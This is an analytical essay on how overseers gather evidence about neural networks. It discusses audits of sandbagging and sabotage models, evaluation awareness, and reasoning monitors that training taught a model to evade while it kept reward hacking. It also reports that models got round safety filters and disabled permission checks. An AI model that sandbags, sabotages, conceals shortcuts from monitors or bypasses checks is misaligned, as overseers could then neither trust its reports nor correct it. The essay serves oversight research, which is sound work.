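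*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives one reason reading activations can fail even when the tool works. The researchers trained models to keep secrets, including one that gives hints about a word without saying it. Showing an auditor the words or features found in the activations usually improved its guesses. This helped less when the auditor asked about the secret directly, and prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply for it) worked better. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations. An auditor should therefore read activations while the model is doing something that depends on the suspected knowledge.

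Internal evidence did better than questioning, but not well enough, in a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. A blue team had 160 hours of work to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying linear probes for deception.

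The blue team classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, whereas calling every model harmless would have given three right answers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so the methods that looked only at outputs failed. The probes flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also flagged harmless models because the red team had trained models to overuse double negatives, which set off the probes.

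The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models, which raised its score to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on that test. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so the blue team couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. This matters less to an overseer who only wants to know what a model can do, because the training reveals the ability whether or not the model was sandbagging. The overseer needs access to the weights to use this method, but doesn't need to understand them.

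An audit can also succeed without internal evidence if the model doesn't conceal its behavior. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

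The agent's summary and average scores had exposed only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained evidence against the other two, but it was lost in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehavior. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An overseer who receives only a developer's averages could miss the same kind of evidence. Access to the transcripts would help, since reading them takes no special expertise.

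All these audits used deliberately planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to have such a behavior changes a small, readable part of the network, so behaviors that arise on their own may be harder to find. Success on planted behaviors is best treated as a minimum requirement for an auditing method.

### Internal evidence in release assessments

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's cards have included evidence from activations, such as the features that flagged suspicious transcripts during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. So far, Anthropic has mostly used this evidence to check whether the behavioral tests can be trusted.

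Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one network with different safeguards, is a good example. White-box analyses take up about four of the roughly 50 pages in its alignment assessment, in a part on the assessment's reliability. The summary of findings cites behavioral tests and monitoring inside the company. For example, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model got around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

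Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing what its models had done in recent cybersecurity tests. It therefore based the change on an incident anyone could understand rather than on a reading of activations.

A later card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, describes using activations to study whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass every test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains the method. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge model scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

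Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The true share of transcripts with some awareness could be higher, because scores from 2 to 5 include cases where the model represented the situation as a test but the judge saw no link to its actions.

The post's main objection is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behavior. A model might choose a more cautious answer because it suspects a test, or it might point out the test and act as it would have anyway. The 43% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases. A judge's opinion that a reading is connected to a choice can't replace an intervention. Researchers could suppress the representation of being tested, rerun the same conversations and count how often the choice changes. They would also have to suppress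 unrelated directions of similar strength to rule out general disruption as the cause.

Anthropic's confidence depends on the kind of misbehavior. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in most situations. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, the training its models received, and the alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

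For severe misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, the report makes the more modest claim that the expected harm is low, partly because safeguards would limit the damage. It acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that this kind of misalignment may be harder to find than expected. The more modest claim is justified because thousands of test conversations would probably have revealed a behavior that appears everywhere, but might not reveal one with a rare trigger.

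The four arguments for "very unlikely" can also fail together. If models can recognize tests and behave well in them, both the current assessment and much of the experience with earlier models become less reliable. An overseer should ask how much confidence would remain in that case before treating four moderate reasons as one strong one.

### Are networks "white boxes"?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who also worked on the tuned lens, draw a much more optimistic conclusion from access to a network's internals. In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), they call networks "white boxes" because people can read and change everything inside them with almost no effort. Gradient descent uses this access to adjust every weight towards the behavior the trainers want. Nobody can do this to a brain, so parents, schools and employers have to influence people from outside, by persuasion, reward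 and punishment, and this works fairly well most of the time. Pope and Belrose conclude that AI systems should be easier to control than people.

They also argue that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan from a network, because the same weights could instead improve the network's performance.

In the terms used here, a "white box" is an accessible system, but it can still be opaque. The post *quick takes on ai is easy to control* replies that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Its author accepts that access is a reason for hope and that studying networks has significant advantages over studying brains, but considers progress in interpretability too slow to justify much of that hope.

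The small networks show where editing without understanding stops working. Networks A and B both have zero loss on the four training inputs, so the loss gives gradient descent no information about which one the trainers would prefer. If the trainers care what the network does at (10, 0), they have to include that input in the training data or understand the network well enough to predict its output there.

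The argument about secret plans has a similar gap. Recall the version of Network A with an added unit:

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 10·ReLU(x1 − 5)

The added unit is off for all four training inputs, so the gradient for its weights is 0 and gradient descent doesn't change them. Pope and Belrose are still partly right, because weight decay, where developers use it, would gradually weaken a unit that never helps with the training data. But it would not remove a unit that also did something useful, and many units in a large network probably do.

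Experiments give each side some support. In the sandbagging game, training on one correct answer restored the ability the models were hiding, although nobody understood how they were hiding it. No comparable treatment exists for a person who pretends not to know something. But training the models on other tests, where they were not sandbagging, did not restore the ability. Training worked when the overseer had a correct example from the situation that mattered, and an overseer worried about an unforeseen situation has no such example.

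A commenter on Schliesser's post points out that a ruler can send an auditor to ask officials why they made a decision, but no auditor can learn in the same way how a language model produced an output. The commenter admits that officials may lie or misremember. Nobody can make an official decide the same case again with one fact changed, whereas anyone with a network's weights can run that test thousands of times. Networks are therefore much easier to experiment on, but we can judge people more easily from ordinary experience because we know a good deal about what they want and how they behave in new situations.

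Pope and Belrose have a strong case that access makes oversight easier, but they don't establish that it makes oversight easy. The most powerful tool that access provides changes behavior only where someone has specified what the behavior should be. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes treats the dispute about the term "white box" as minor. He worries more that competition and poor coordination could lead to disaster even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution.

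### Written reasoning as a substitute

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it takes no special tools and often helps. Another commenter on Schliesser's post describes testing a language model that filtered stories for explicit sex. It passed stories that only implied attraction between characters. Its written reasoning showed that it had identified the implied attraction but had followed an instruction that mentioned only explicit sex. Someone who wanted to block romance too would have known at once to change the instruction.

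Written reasoning can also expose bad intentions. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".

But the network generates its reasoning as it generates any other output, with a forward pass through the same weights for each token, and the text doesn't describe how those passes worked. A model can also use information that it never writes down. So the reasoning, like any other explanation, may or may not be faithful to the computation, and training can change how faithful it is.

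For example, a small training run at Google put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Models in training can learn reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Pressure on the reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning these shortcuts while it still takes them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

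| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. By the end there were 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 were mentioned. Silent shortcuts had become about four times as common, while mentioned ones had fallen by only about a tenth, far less than the words had.

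Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, which suggests the pressure caused the decline. The first run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Avoiding such pressure probably keeps the reasoning more useful but doesn't guarantee that it is complete. At the start of the run, before the pressure had much effect, more than one shortcut in ten already went unmentioned in the reasoning. Google could measure this only because it had the solutions themselves as a second source of evidence.

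Some models can also control what their reasoning reveals. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model that can hide something may not be doing so, but the ability makes it less reassuring when its reasoning shows no signs of a problem.

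### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evidence an overseer needs depends on the claim. One realistic case that other people can reproduce is enough to establish that a behavior is present, whether the auditor found it by reading activations, by searching the training data or by luck. A model's confession is not enough. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have.

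To claim that a behavior is rare, an overseer needs a random sample of normal use. If the behavior never occurs in n random cases, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean cases, the overseer can say that it happens less than once in 1,000 uses. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still do it up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also doesn't apply to people who choose their inputs to cause trouble.

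To claim that a behavior is absent, an auditor also has to know how likely the search was to find it. Let p be the probability that the model has the behavior before the audit, and d the probability that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, then:

P(behavior is present) = p·(1 − d) / (p·(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Blind audits are useful because they supply estimates of d. Suppose p is 10%. The best tool in *AuditBench* found 86.6% of the behaviors in the easiest type of model, and a clean result from an audit with that success rate would reduce p to about 1.5%. On the hardest type, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and a clean result at that rate would reduce p only to about 8%. Nobody knows which type a frontier model resembles, so a clean audit of one could be strong evidence or almost none.

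An overseer who can't rule something out may still have to act. Schliesser quotes George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, as saying that when aircraft investigators have no way to rule out a possible cause of a crash, that alone can be reason enough to guard against it in future.

The claim that a behavior will not arise on new inputs needs the strongest evidence. Past tests can't establish it, since new inputs may activate parts of the network that were inactive during testing. Establishing it requires either a proof that covers the new inputs or an explanation of the mechanism that has already predicted the network's behavior in unfamiliar cases. Researchers have produced such proofs for small classifiers and explanations of narrow behaviors in language models, but nothing close for the whole behavior of a frontier model. The undetectability theorem shows that even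 for small networks, access to every weight isn't always enough to establish the claim.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Access it usually takes | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This behavior is present" | A realistic case that others can reproduce | Queries, ideally with control over the exact text | A feature label, or a confession |
| "This part of the network causes it" | Changing the part changes the behavior, and changing comparable parts does not | Activations that the auditor can overwrite | A probe that can read the information |
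| "It is rare in normal use" | A large random sample of real use | Usage logs | A developer's average scores on its own tests |
| "The tests reflect real use" | The same behavior when researchers suppress signs of test awareness, and in monitored real use | Activations and usage logs | Written reasoning that never mentions a test |
| "The company did not know about it" | Test results, internal reports and interviews with staff | Company records | Any study of the weights |
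| "It is absent" | A clean search by methods with a known detection rate on similar models, or a proof for all permitted inputs | Weights, training data and permission to train the model | A clean search with an unknown detection rate |
| "It will not arise on new inputs" | A proof that covers those inputs, or a tested mechanism that predicts them | Weights, and usually new research | Good past performance, or a reassuring trace of one answer |

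## Relying on a network that nobody can explain

An overseer often has to decide about a network before anyone has the evidence needed for the strongest claims in the table above. A hospital must choose whether to use a network that reads scans, and a regulator must choose whether to allow it. Saying no has drawbacks too, because the hospital will then keep using whatever it uses now. Some philosophers argue that relying on an unexplained network can be reasonable if enough evidence from outside the network supports doing so.

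### Computational reliabilism

The fullest version of this argument comes from Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates the theory with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Applied to computer simulations, the theory becomes:

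If S believes p as a result of m, and m is a reliable simulation, then S is justified in believing p.

A simulation is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. S doesn't have to follow its steps, but does need grounds for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four kinds:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
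- Robustness. Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher.
- A history of successes and failures with the techniques involved.
- Expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the judgment of whether a result is plausible.

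Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weaker than verification and validation because it can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no way to measure the difference. Each of these grounds must itself be reliable. If a simulation needs random starting positions and its random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however well the rest of the program works. They admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

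Some of these grounds are weaker for a trained network. Engineers can verify that the software multiplies correctly, but they have no equations for "tumor" to compare the weights with. Robustness across several networks is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same X-ray images, since all of them may rely on the same hospital label. The case for relying on a network therefore has to depend mostly on validation.

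*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that high accuracy still isn't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it to the distance between someone's eyes. He therefore requires a reliable system to perform well, draw on sound knowledge of its subject, and survive testing and debate by other people.

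Durán also thinks that looking inside this network would not help, because the functions that produced an output cannot justify it. That seems too strong. A readout showing that the network relied on the lighting in police photos would have been a good reason to reject the results.

### Evidence from outside the network

Opacity does little harm when people can check an output by other means. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, writes that independent verification makes opacity irrelevant to whether we know something. In 2021, for example, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that the two were connected. The researchers found the three geometric quantities that most influenced the network's predictions, guessed at a formula, corrected it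 when they found counterexamples, and proved the result. The network doesn't appear in the proof, so nobody needs to understand it to accept the theorem.

Many outputs are harder to check. A judge can't find out today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, and a summary of 10,000 documents is useful because nobody has time to read them.

In such cases, it helps to know how the things a network responds to are related to the thing its users care about. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence about this connection. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

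- One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the diseases themselves.
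- A third guesses sexual orientation from photos on dating sites. Shown five photos each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time. The researchers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for dating profiles.

Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty, not opacity, mainly limits what we can learn from such networks. But she is writing about understanding, and an overseer may need only correct answers. Deep Patient could predict well from test orders as long as doctors kept ordering tests in the same way.

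The link matters when the network is used in a new place. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgment. An overseer who knows what a system's success depends on can ask whether the new hospital has it too.

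This advice is difficult to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no single subject. Evidence that a model translates well is almost no help in judging its advice on drug doses, so an overseer has to assess each use separately.

### Are human experts any less opaque?

Anders Søgaard compares the opacity of networks with that of people. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in Eric, who sleeps badly and has bushy eyebrows. Eric suspects that his eyebrows influenced her, but nobody can find out. Even Mary may not know, because people are often wrong about why they made a decision. If a network had made the diagnosis, an investigator could in theory print out the whole computation. Developers could also have kept a record of the network's training, whereas no hospital has a complete record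 of Mary's experience.

Duede replies that we rely on experts because other people can evaluate their reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this is sound only if somebody has checked the proof. If a network has anything like reasons for its outputs, nobody has been able to check them. In his view, methods that show which parts of an input mattered don't give us reasons we can check either. They estimate how the output would change with a different input, and we don't usually have to infer an expert's reasons from estimates of how she would have answered a different question.

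This reply is more convincing for theorems than for diagnoses. A radiologist may see a tumor at a glance and find the reasons afterwards, so a hospital relies mostly on her training and record. But a good record is better evidence of reliability in a person than in a network, because people fail in familiar ways. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. A radiologist would not make this mistake, and nobody is entirely sure why the patch works.

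Mary's bias affects her own patients, but if a thousand hospitals use the same network, they will all make the same mistakes.

When a doctor and a network disagree, reliabilism seems to advise following whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that the answer can depend on which group of patients we use to compare them. Suppose the network is right for 95% of all patients and the doctor for 90%, but for patients over 80 the figures are 70% and 85%. Someone treating an 85-year-old should presumably follow the doctor. A narrower group, such as patients over 80 with kidney disease, might reverse the answer again, and at some point the group will be too small for a comparison.

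### What 3,000 clean trials support

Suppose a network that answers questions about medicines makes no serious error in 3,000 independent trials, drawn at random from real questions. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is:

P(no errors in 3,000 trials) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a network's error rate were 0.001, the probability of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.0497, just under 5%, and any higher error rate would make it lower. Therefore, 3,000 clean trials give a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 1,000. The same calculation gives the general rule that n clean trials support an upper bound of about 3/n. To support a bound of 1 in a million, the overseer would need about 3 million clean trials.

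Duede doubts that a record like this can justify reliance by itself. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use, as Networks A and B do outside their four training inputs. In many fields, unusual events are far more common than they would be under a bell curve, and even a large test set will contain only a few of the many kinds of unusual event.

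The bound can fail even if the network doesn't change. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 questions were about children, and the network makes a serious error on 4% of such questions and on no others. Its overall error rate is 0.08%, which is within the bound, and it has about a 9% chance of answering all 3,000 questions without a serious error. If a children's hospital then adopts it, every question is about a child, and the error rate is 4%, 40 times the bound. The hospital should have looked only at the 60 questions about children, which support a bound of about 1 in 20.

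Other differences between trials and use weaken the result by different amounts:

| What went wrong | Error rate that 3,000 clean trials can then rule out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Above about 1 in 1,000 |
| The graders miss half of all serious errors | Above about 1 in 500 |
| 1% of real questions are of a kind missing from the trials | Above about 1 in 90 |
| The trials are 30 questions, each reworded 100 times, and rewording never matters | Above about 1 in 10 |
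| The network recognizes every trial as a test and may behave differently in use | None |

The third row assumes the worst case, that the network gets every question of the missing kind wrong. The last row is an extreme version of a real problem, since Anthropic has found signs that its recent models often recognize tests. More trials of the same kind would not help, so the overseer needs trials that the network can't distinguish from real use, or a sample of real use.

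The count also applies to only one version of the network. If the developer retrains it, the overseer needs new trials, or evidence that the change could not have affected the behavior that was tested.

### Who answers for the network?

A good record doesn't settle who is responsible when the network fails. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, distinguishes trust from reliance. A rope we rely on can fail, but only someone who can take responsibility can betray our trust. Scientists often use instruments they don't understand. Koskinen defends the view that this is acceptable because somebody else understands the instrument and will answer for it. Nobody understands a deep network well enough to answer for it.

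She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe how scientists actually use opaque systems, but objects that they leave out responsibility. This matters partly because systems contain value judgments. A network that reads scans has to balance false alarms against missed tumors. If an engineer chose the balance, a patient can ask the engineer to defend it, but training may have set it without anyone choosing or noticing it.

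Koskinen's argument, which concerns scientific research, shows that nobody can fully answer for how the network reaches its outputs, but the people who decided to use it can still answer for that decision. A court could hold a hospital liable for choosing a network it had tested badly, or for ignoring early complaints. An injured patient could then receive compensation and learn what the trials had shown. But without knowing why the network failed, nobody can tell the next patient whether it will fail again.

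Putting a person in charge of the final decision can help. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If an autonomous weapon made the same error, it could kill someone before anybody noticed.

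The guard doesn't need to know how the system works. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) treats control as a matter of degree that depends on "tracking", how far a system's behavior conforms to its users' standards, and "tracing", how far someone can follow how it got its result. The guard can check the system's output against the video without being able to trace the computation.

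But Wood and Rebera warn that a person in the loop may not be able to intervene. No trader can react fast enough to stop a high-frequency trade, and people who work with a machine for long enough may stop questioning it. An overseer can test whether reviewers have stopped questioning the machine by adding known errors to the material they check and counting how many they catch.

### Rudin's alternative

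The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people in 2019 to avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions and to use models that are interpretable from the start. This is often practical when a decision depends on a few meaningful facts. A bank could score loan applicants with a short list of rules about income, debts and missed payments, which any applicant could check. Rudin disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate. The bank can test this by building both kinds and comparing them on the same past applications. If they do equally well, it has little reason to use the opaque one.

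Language is much harder. The simplest readable language model is a table that lists, for every pair of tokens, how often each token came next in the training text. Every entry has a plain meaning. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table has 10 billion rows, and it still ignores everything before the last two tokens, so it couldn't answer a one-sentence question. Each further token of context would multiply the number of rows by 100,000.

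The sparse transformers described earlier are a more serious attempt, but they need far more computation than ordinary models and are still only partly readable. On this evidence, nobody can yet replace a general-purpose language model with a readable one that does the same work.

Rudin's advice can still apply to part of the work. The bank could use a language model to copy the income and debts from an applicant's documents, have a clerk check the figures, and then apply the bank's readable rules. A person can verify what the opaque step produces, and the decision stays interpretable. This doesn't work for a chatbot that gives open-ended medical advice, because the language model's answer is the advice.

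### When reliance is reasonable

The evidence an overseer should ask for depends on what happens if the network is wrong. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that higher stakes call for more outside evidence connecting a model to its subject and more transparency about how the model reaches its conclusions. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be fine for sorting vacation photos but unacceptable for setting radiation doses.

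Relying on an unexplained network is easiest to defend when a competent person checks each output before it can do harm. When nobody can do that, it is reasonable if:

- the trials resemble the intended use, and the error rate they support is low enough for the harm an error would cause;
- independent evidence connects what the network responds to with what its users want to know;
- the network does at least as well as the available alternative on the same cases;
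- a named person or organization answers for its use, watches for failures, and has the time and authority to stop it.

These conditions should be checked again whenever there is a new version of the network or a new group of users, because a system that once met them may no longer do so. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as providing "defeasible reasons" to act on a system's outputs, meaning reasons that later evidence can overturn.

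Some errors are so harmful that an overseer could accept them only at a rate too low to confirm by testing. If a disaster were acceptable only once in a billion uses, it would take about 3 billion trials without a disaster to show that the network was safe enough. In such cases it is better to limit what the network can do, because a limit can work even if nobody knows how the network makes its decisions. Durán recalls the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors gave patients radiation overdoses. It had no backup mechanism to stop a software failure from harming patients. A separate device that cut off the beam at a maximum dose would have protected them even if nobody had found the errors.
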